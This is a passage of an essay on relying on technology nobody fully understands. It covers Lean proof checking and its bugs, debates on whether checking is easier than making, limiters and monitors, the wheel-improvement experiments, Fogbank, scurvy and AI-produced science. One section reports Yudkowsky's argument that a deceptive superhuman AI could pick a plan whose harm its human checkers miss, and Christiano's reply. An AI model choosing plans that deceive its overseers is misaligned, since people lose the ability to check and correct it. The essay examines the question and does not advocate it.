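Even when a computer checks the proof, somebody still has to read the theorem, which for the Riemann hypothesis and its extensions takes a little over twenty lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. Even a short statement can be wrong. In the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but they could miss a mistake that made a theorem too easy, since the proof would pass.

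The code may also prove something other than what readers expect. OpenAI released about 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026. Buzzard counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. In such a case, someone who studies the written proof may be learning an explanation that the computer never checked.

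The checker can be faulty too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of a definition. A slightly outdated version of a second checker also accepted the false proof, because of a different bug. A third checker had the same bug as Lean's kernel, in a part that its developer's unfinished proof of correctness had not yet reached.

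Lean's developers fixed the bug and have since added checkers with proofs of their own. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one that can't accept a contradiction because of a programming mistake in the checker, provided that a standard form of set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles it could still cause trouble, so there is also a version in another programming language. The Riemann proof passed both. (Claude wrote the first of these under close supervision, which would be more worrying if other people's checkers hadn't agreed.)

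With a device, there is the further question of whether the proof describes the real thing. In 2005 researchers proved that the procedure by which a phone and a Wi-Fi router agree on an encryption key was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the security of Wi-Fi connections anyway:

1. The router sends the phone a message that completes the agreement. The phone installs the key and starts a counter, which ensures that it encrypts each packet differently.
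2. An attacker blocks the phone's reply, so the router sends the message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter.
4. The phone now encrypts new packets in the same way as earlier ones, and the attacker can compare them to work out what they contain.

The theorem was still true, because the attacker never learned the key. But the researchers' model did not include the phone installing the key. A test that repeated the message would have revealed the fault, but the proof gave no reason to run one.

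Amazon uses tests to narrow the gap between a model and the real program for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers prove security properties of a model written in Lean, then run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Confidence that the proofs apply to the real program therefore depends on how good those tests are.

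### Whether checking is easier than making

People can rely on machine-made designs they don't understand only if checking a design is easier than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Engineers needed years to write the software for Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. However, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and scientists would need years to evaluate a diet that someone invented in seconds. An answer key or a thorough set of tests, prepared in advance, makes every later check quick.

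In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John D. Cook notes that a computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible. He also notes that showing a problem has no solution is usually harder than checking a solution someone has found. Showing that software is safe is often the harder kind of task, because it means showing that no dangerous input exists. For example, anyone can see whether Instagram loads their photos, but not whether it is leaking their password.

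John Wentworth, who tested the air conditioner, argues that checking a solution isn't generally easier than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, for instance, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops. He thinks people get the opposite impression from NP, a class of problems defined as those whose solutions are easy to check. He also describes a buyer who hires a contractor to write part of an app. To verify the code formally, the buyer would have to specify exactly what it should do, which Wentworth expects to be at least as much work as writing the code. A buyer who isn't an expert may not know which questions to ask.

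Paul Christiano replied that the buyer doesn't have to accept every program. If a contractor delivers one that stops only if some unsolved conjecture is false, the buyer can tell them to try again. This is a good answer to the first example, because a maker can stick to products that are easy to check, as Alpöge did by releasing the proof in Lean. The same proof is a counterexample to Wentworth's claim about specifications, because its statement takes about twenty lines and the proof takes 17 million. But mathematicians had spent more than a century making that statement precise, and most buyers of apps can't say what they want that exactly. They also can't send back a product because of a flaw they haven't noticed.

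Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* that no plan from a superhuman AI could be both powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems and simple enough for people to check before using it. He argues that such an AI would know of possibilities that people don't, so a deceptive one could choose a plan whose harm people would miss.

Christiano considers this probably wrong and certainly overconfident, because he thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also doubts that people need a single decisive plan, since AI systems could contribute to AI safety research and people could evaluate each contribution.

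Christiano's comparison is weaker when the maker is trying to deceive the checker, or when nobody can try the plan on a small scale first. Yudkowsky's claim covers every plan an AI might produce, and he hasn't shown that all of them would be impossible to check. The Riemann proof shows that people can verify in a day something they don't understand and had failed to produce for over 160 years. They could verify it because they agreed on what it had to prove, but nobody has a comparably precise specification of a good outcome for the world.

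Another AI system can do part of the checking. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike points out that judging whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. This helps people check the bugs that the second system reports. If it reports none, they again have to consider how reliably it has found bugs in the past.

### Simple parts around an opaque one

Engineers can sometimes leave a part unexplained and add a simple device to handle its faults. For evolved circuits, Thompson and Layzell suggested a monitor that detects a fault and resets the circuit to a safe starting state. The monitor can be simple enough to verify even if the circuit isn't. Many small computers have a similar device, a watchdog timer, which restarts the computer if the program stops sending it a regular signal. This catches a program that has frozen, but not one that keeps running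 and gives wrong answers.

A limiter prevents a particular bad outcome whatever the opaque part does. Suppose a neural network controls the heater in a water tank that must never exceed 90°C. A separate switch reads the temperature every 2 seconds and can cut the power. The heater warms the water by at most 0.5°C per second, and its stored heat can add another 3°C after the power goes off. The switch therefore has to act at

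90 − (2 × 0.5) − 3 = 86°C.

If the reading is just under 86°C, the water can reach 87°C before the next reading and 90°C after the switch cuts the power. The proof depends on the heater, the sensor and the switch but not on the network, so it holds even if the network's behaviour is completely unpredictable. It no longer applies if somebody fits a more powerful heater.

A backstop can also greatly reduce the amount of testing. In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed systems in which a complicated part works alongside one simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Suppose 30,000 clean trials show that the network lets the water overheat less than once in 10,000 uses, and engineers put the chance that the limiter contains any fault at 1 in 1,000. The chance that both fail on a given use is then at most

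1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million.

Showing the same thing by testing the whole system would take 30 million trials without a failure. We can't multiply the failure probabilities of two complicated programs this way, because the programs may fail on the same inputs, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A limiter without faults never fails, however difficult the input. The 1 in 1,000 figure is still a judgement, and the calculation is invalid if the same mistaken belief about the tank affects both numbers.

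This approach needs something measurable to monitor and a safe state to return to. A water heater has both, since its temperature can be measured and it can be switched off. An aircraft can't switch off its controls in flight, so it needs a simpler backup controller that can fly it. When a program sends out confidential data that looks like ordinary traffic, there is no signal like temperature to monitor, and a reset won't bring the data back.

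## What is lost when nobody understands a technology

People can lose little at first when nobody understands a technology. They can still improve it by keeping the changes that make it work better, as a search algorithm does, and they have probably developed many tools and medicines this way. The losses tend to appear later, when something breaks or conditions change.

### A faster wheel

In an experiment published in 2019 by Maxime Derex and colleagues, French university students took turns trying to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. Each of the wheel's four spokes carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. A student chose an arrangement on a computer, an experimenter set up the real wheel, and a program timed it. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student.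 There were 14 chains of five students.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Placing the weights close to the hub lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Placing the top and right-hand weights further out than the others moves the centre of mass off the axle, which gives the wheel a better start. The fastest wheel is a compromise between these two effects.

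After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five. De Jong and De Haro use what-if questions like these to assess understanding.

The first students in the chains finished with an average speed of 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth students reached 145.7 metres per hour, or about 25 seconds. The maximum was about 154, so the chains achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement still possible after the first student. Understanding did not improve. The first students scored an average of 4.60 out of 10 and the fifth students 4.47, while guessing would give about 3.3.

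In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 6 one about both, and 18 an irrelevant one. Those who received a theory about only one principle did better on questions about that principle but worse on questions about the other.

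The likely reason is that the theory narrowed what the students tried. Those who had read about inertia mostly built balanced wheels, so they never saw what an off-centre weight could do. Derex told Scientific American, in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that such students "get stuck with a partially correct solution."

### Whether understanding really stood still

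François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test had hidden an improvement in understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* points out that "no difference" was always a wrong answer. Students who expected the three answers to be right about equally often would choose it about a third of the time, which would lower their scores whatever they knew. The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. This time understanding rose along with speed. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, the group proposes that people who inherit a design work out the reasoning behind it instead of copying it blindly, and so converge on good solutions.

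A third version, with 90 participants in Gothenburg, gave a mixed result. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) report in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* that the written theories improved over the first four generations, and that better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that this test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them.

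That criticism seems too harsh. Someone who understands why a wheel is fast should be able to say which of two wheels is faster. The theories are also weaker evidence of understanding than they look, since every participant after the first had read the previous person's theory and could improve its wording without understanding the wheel much better.

Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, raised a different objection, telling Scientific American that the students "do not tinker at random". They avoided arrangements that would have worsened both the wheel's start and its final speed. Derex and colleagues agree that the students' intuitions must have sped up the improvement. So the students were unlike a computer making random changes, even if they couldn't explain their choices.

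Bow makers in Tanzania also seem to work with partial understanding. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled makers among the Hadza, who hunt with bows every day. The researchers asked, for instance, whether an arrow would fly faster if the string sat further from the bow. The makers understood some of the trade-offs in a bow but not others, and older makers knew no more than younger ones. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than an attempt to improve performance.

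Matthew Carter's essay *The Legibility Problem* (Asimov Press, 2026) mentions a larger-scale example from medicine, the diabetes drug metformin. Millions of people have taken it over some 70 years, but researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors can prescribe it anyway because trials have shown what it does to patients.

These cases suggest that a technology can get very good while its makers understand only part of it. But understanding was less necessary in the wheel experiment than it often is, because the wheel rolled for less than a minute in each attempt, a bad wheel did no harm, and the track never changed.

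### Making the same thing again

Fogbank is a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s and later dismantled the factory. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76 warhead.

By then NNSA had few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. NNSA considered an easier substitute but was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had a record of successful nuclear tests, and computer models weren't yet good enough to show that the substitute would behave the same way.

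In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million went on solving the production problems.
- $23 million went on developing a substitute after all.
- $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

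TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises the explanation from a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal. Staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from old records, but the new material was purer than the original and lacked an impurity that the warheads needed. Nobody seems to have written down that the impurity mattered.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the agency's answers to common questions, in which NNSA denied ever losing the recipe or the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. It blamed the closure of the factory, the retirement of experienced staff and the usual difficulties of starting complex production. This can be reconciled with the auditors' account, because an organisation can keep a recipe without knowing which of its features are essential, and that gap in its knowledge may not show until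 somebody changes the equipment.

The lost knowledge was only one cause of the delay. The new factory opened about a year late, after a dispute over safety rules, and NNSA used a small pilot plant less than it had planned. With more time to experiment, the staff might have found the impurity sooner.

A manufacturer whose design came from an automated search has the exact layout but may not know which details it can change. If its factory switched to a slightly different metal, it would have to test the whole device again.

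### Finding a rare fault

In 1991 and 1994 two Boeing 737s rolled over and crashed as they approached American airports, killing 157 people. Investigators could not at first explain the 1991 crash. They suspected the valve that moves the rudder, but the valves from the wreckage seemed to work.

The valve has one slide inside another. In a test, engineers pumped hot hydraulic fluid into a very cold valve, and it jammed. They worked out that if the outer slide stuck in certain positions, the inner one could travel too far and turn the rudder opposite to the direction the pilot wanted. Afterwards the valve could work normally and show no damage. The US National Transportation Safety Board reached its conclusion in 1999, and Boeing redesigned the system.

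The investigators found this fault partly because they knew what each slide was for and could ask what would happen if it stuck. Engineers investigating a pixelated amplifier can simulate damage to any part of it, which helps, but they would have less idea where to start. Thompson and Layzell had no working simulation.

### Changing the conditions

From 1795 the Royal Navy gave its sailors lemon juice, and scurvy nearly disappeared from its ships. Nobody knew about vitamin C, and many people thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy. In the 1860s the navy switched to limes from the West Indies, which were at least as acidic and came from British colonies.

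Lime juice contains much less vitamin C than lemon juice, and the way suppliers processed and stored it destroyed some of that. Steamships had made voyages shorter, so for years few people noticed how weak the juice was. Then scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition that had sailed with lime juice in 1875. Some doctors concluded that citrus had never been the real cure and blamed spoiled meat. In 1918, experiments on guinea pigs showed that lime juice was much weaker than lemon juice.

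The treatment worked very well until the navy changed it. The change was harmful, but a wrong explanation of the treatment made it look harmless. People who know they have no explanation may be safer, because they have more reason to test a substitute before relying on it. Thompson had no theory of how his tone detector worked that could mislead him, and he and Layzell found by testing that it worked worse on another chip.

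### Taking over from the machine

Engineers often keep a person in charge of an automatic system in case it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that automation takes away the practice this person needs. Someone who takes over a chemical plant has to steady the process by hand and work out what has gone wrong. An experienced operator moves the plant smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Skills like this fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner.

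Bainbridge wrote about operators who had run their plants by hand before automation. She warned that the next generation would never have learned to do so. She also pointed out that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and didn't recognise what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators noted that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Their mistake therefore reflected a gap in training as well as any loss of skill.

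Colonoscopy provides more direct evidence of lost skill. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and after the centres began using AI to point out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. That is a large drop for three months, but this wasn't a randomised trial, and the doctors were also doing more examinations by then, so tiredness or differences between patients may explain some of it.

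Bainbridge's argument concerns people who once understood the system or could have learned to. If nobody ever understood the system, practice can teach an operator which button to press in a familiar emergency, but the operator has no body of knowledge to draw on in an unfamiliar one. A simple backup controller would then help more than asking the operator to diagnose the problem.

### Who is responsible

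Courts often need to know why a device failed. In 2007 a Toyota Camry sped out of control in Oklahoma and crashed, killing a passenger and injuring the driver. NASA engineers who examined Toyota's electronics for the government reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause for such incidents but couldn't rule one out. At the 2013 trial, Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied the car's source code, described how the failure of one task in the program could leave the throttle open.

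Nobody proved that this had happened in that car. The jury still found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury decided on further damages. Barr described the code as badly tangled, but people had written it, and an expert could trace a possible fault through it. People harmed by a design that nobody understands might have only statistics to offer as evidence.

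Lawmakers can reduce this problem by changing who has to prove what. Under a European Union directive for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A company that sells a device it can't explain therefore takes on more of the risk. But the presumption doesn't show how to prevent the next accident. Lawmakers also can't easily use the same solution in criminal law, because prosecutors normally have to prove what a particular person knew or should have foreseen.

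### When only an AI understands

An AI system may understand a technology that people don't, and it could then make up for several of these losses. Diagnosis is probably the easiest to recover. An AI can read every record of a device, simulate thousands of faults and propose an experiment to tell them apart, and engineers can check its answer by seeing whether the repair works. Adapting a design to new conditions also looks manageable when the computer can run the search again and somebody can test the result.

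Los Alamos already uses AI to recover what its former staff knew. Its chatbot, Terrier, searches more than two million classified documents about weapons (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Most of the people who produced the laboratory's 80 years of records have gone, and one person would have needed about 2,000 years to catalogue the records by hand. Terrier answers with passages from the documents instead of composing its own account, so researchers can check the originals. But if nobody had recorded that the Fogbank impurity mattered, Terrier couldn't have found it in the records. An AI would have to reason from chemistry or run experiments to identify it.

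An AI could also take over when another automatic system fails. That helps if the two systems fail for different reasons, but somebody still has to decide what happens when both fail. Legal responsibility is harder to hand over. An AI can give a court an explanation, but it can't pay damages. The explanation may also come from a system that belongs to the defendant, so the court would need an independent way to check it.

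People already depend on specialists for most of what they own, so depending on an AI is not entirely new. In some ways an AI would be better than an engineer who will retire, because a company can store a copy of a model indefinitely. Three other differences are more worrying.

Thousands of factories might rely on the same model, so one error in it could lead to the same bad repair at all of them. The company that runs the model could raise its price, change it or withdraw it, and a customer with no engineers of its own would have little choice but to accept. And the model might be unavailable during the emergency it is needed for, such as a power cut that also shuts down its data centre.

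The obvious precaution is to keep some people able to do the work, which costs money even when they have nothing to do. Part of the $24 million for the idle warhead plant went to keeping those skills through a one-year delay. Few companies would spend so much on skills they hope never to need. It would be cheaper to require this for only a few systems, such as electricity and water, and to have people practise restoring a basic service without AI.

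### Discoveries that people cannot follow

Carter worries about the same kind of dependence in science. His "legibility problem" is the risk that AI systems will produce scientific knowledge in concepts that people don't share. He distinguishes this from the difficulty of understanding how a neural network works, because here the results themselves are hard to understand. Groups of AI systems doing science might develop their own conventions for writing to one another, and change their concepts faster than people could learn them.

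Carter sees chess as both an encouraging and a discouraging precedent. Grandmasters study with chess programs and are stronger than any earlier generation, yet they can't fully explain the programs' best moves and trust them because they win. Scientific results have no win or loss to show their value. Somebody has to turn them into a drug, a material or a policy, and Carter mainly fears that useful discoveries will lie buried in more output than any institution can read. Instead of slowing AI science down, he proposes new archives for its findings, AI systems that explain discoveries rather than make them, and research on how communities of AI scientists diverge from human ones.

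He goes too far when he writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed." Metformin, his own example, shows that doctors can use a drug without knowing its mechanism. They need to know which patients should take it, how much to give, and what harm it might do, but trials can answer those questions. His worry about volume is stronger. Trials are slow and expensive, and people often use a proposed mechanism to decide which of many candidates to test. Without a mechanism they can follow, they would have to let an AI choose or pick almost at random.

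Mathematics may reach this point first, since AI systems already produce proofs faster than specialists such as Harvey and Shpilka can study them. Fewer young people may now train for that work. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said that in the last couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Nearly all of them replied before OpenAI published its hundreds of results on 6 October.

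The survey measured what people expected to do, and many may stay. It also didn't test whether they could explain a machine's proof. But training an expert takes a decade or more, so if most of these people do leave, universities couldn't quickly replace them, even if they later wanted more people who could read the machines' proofs.
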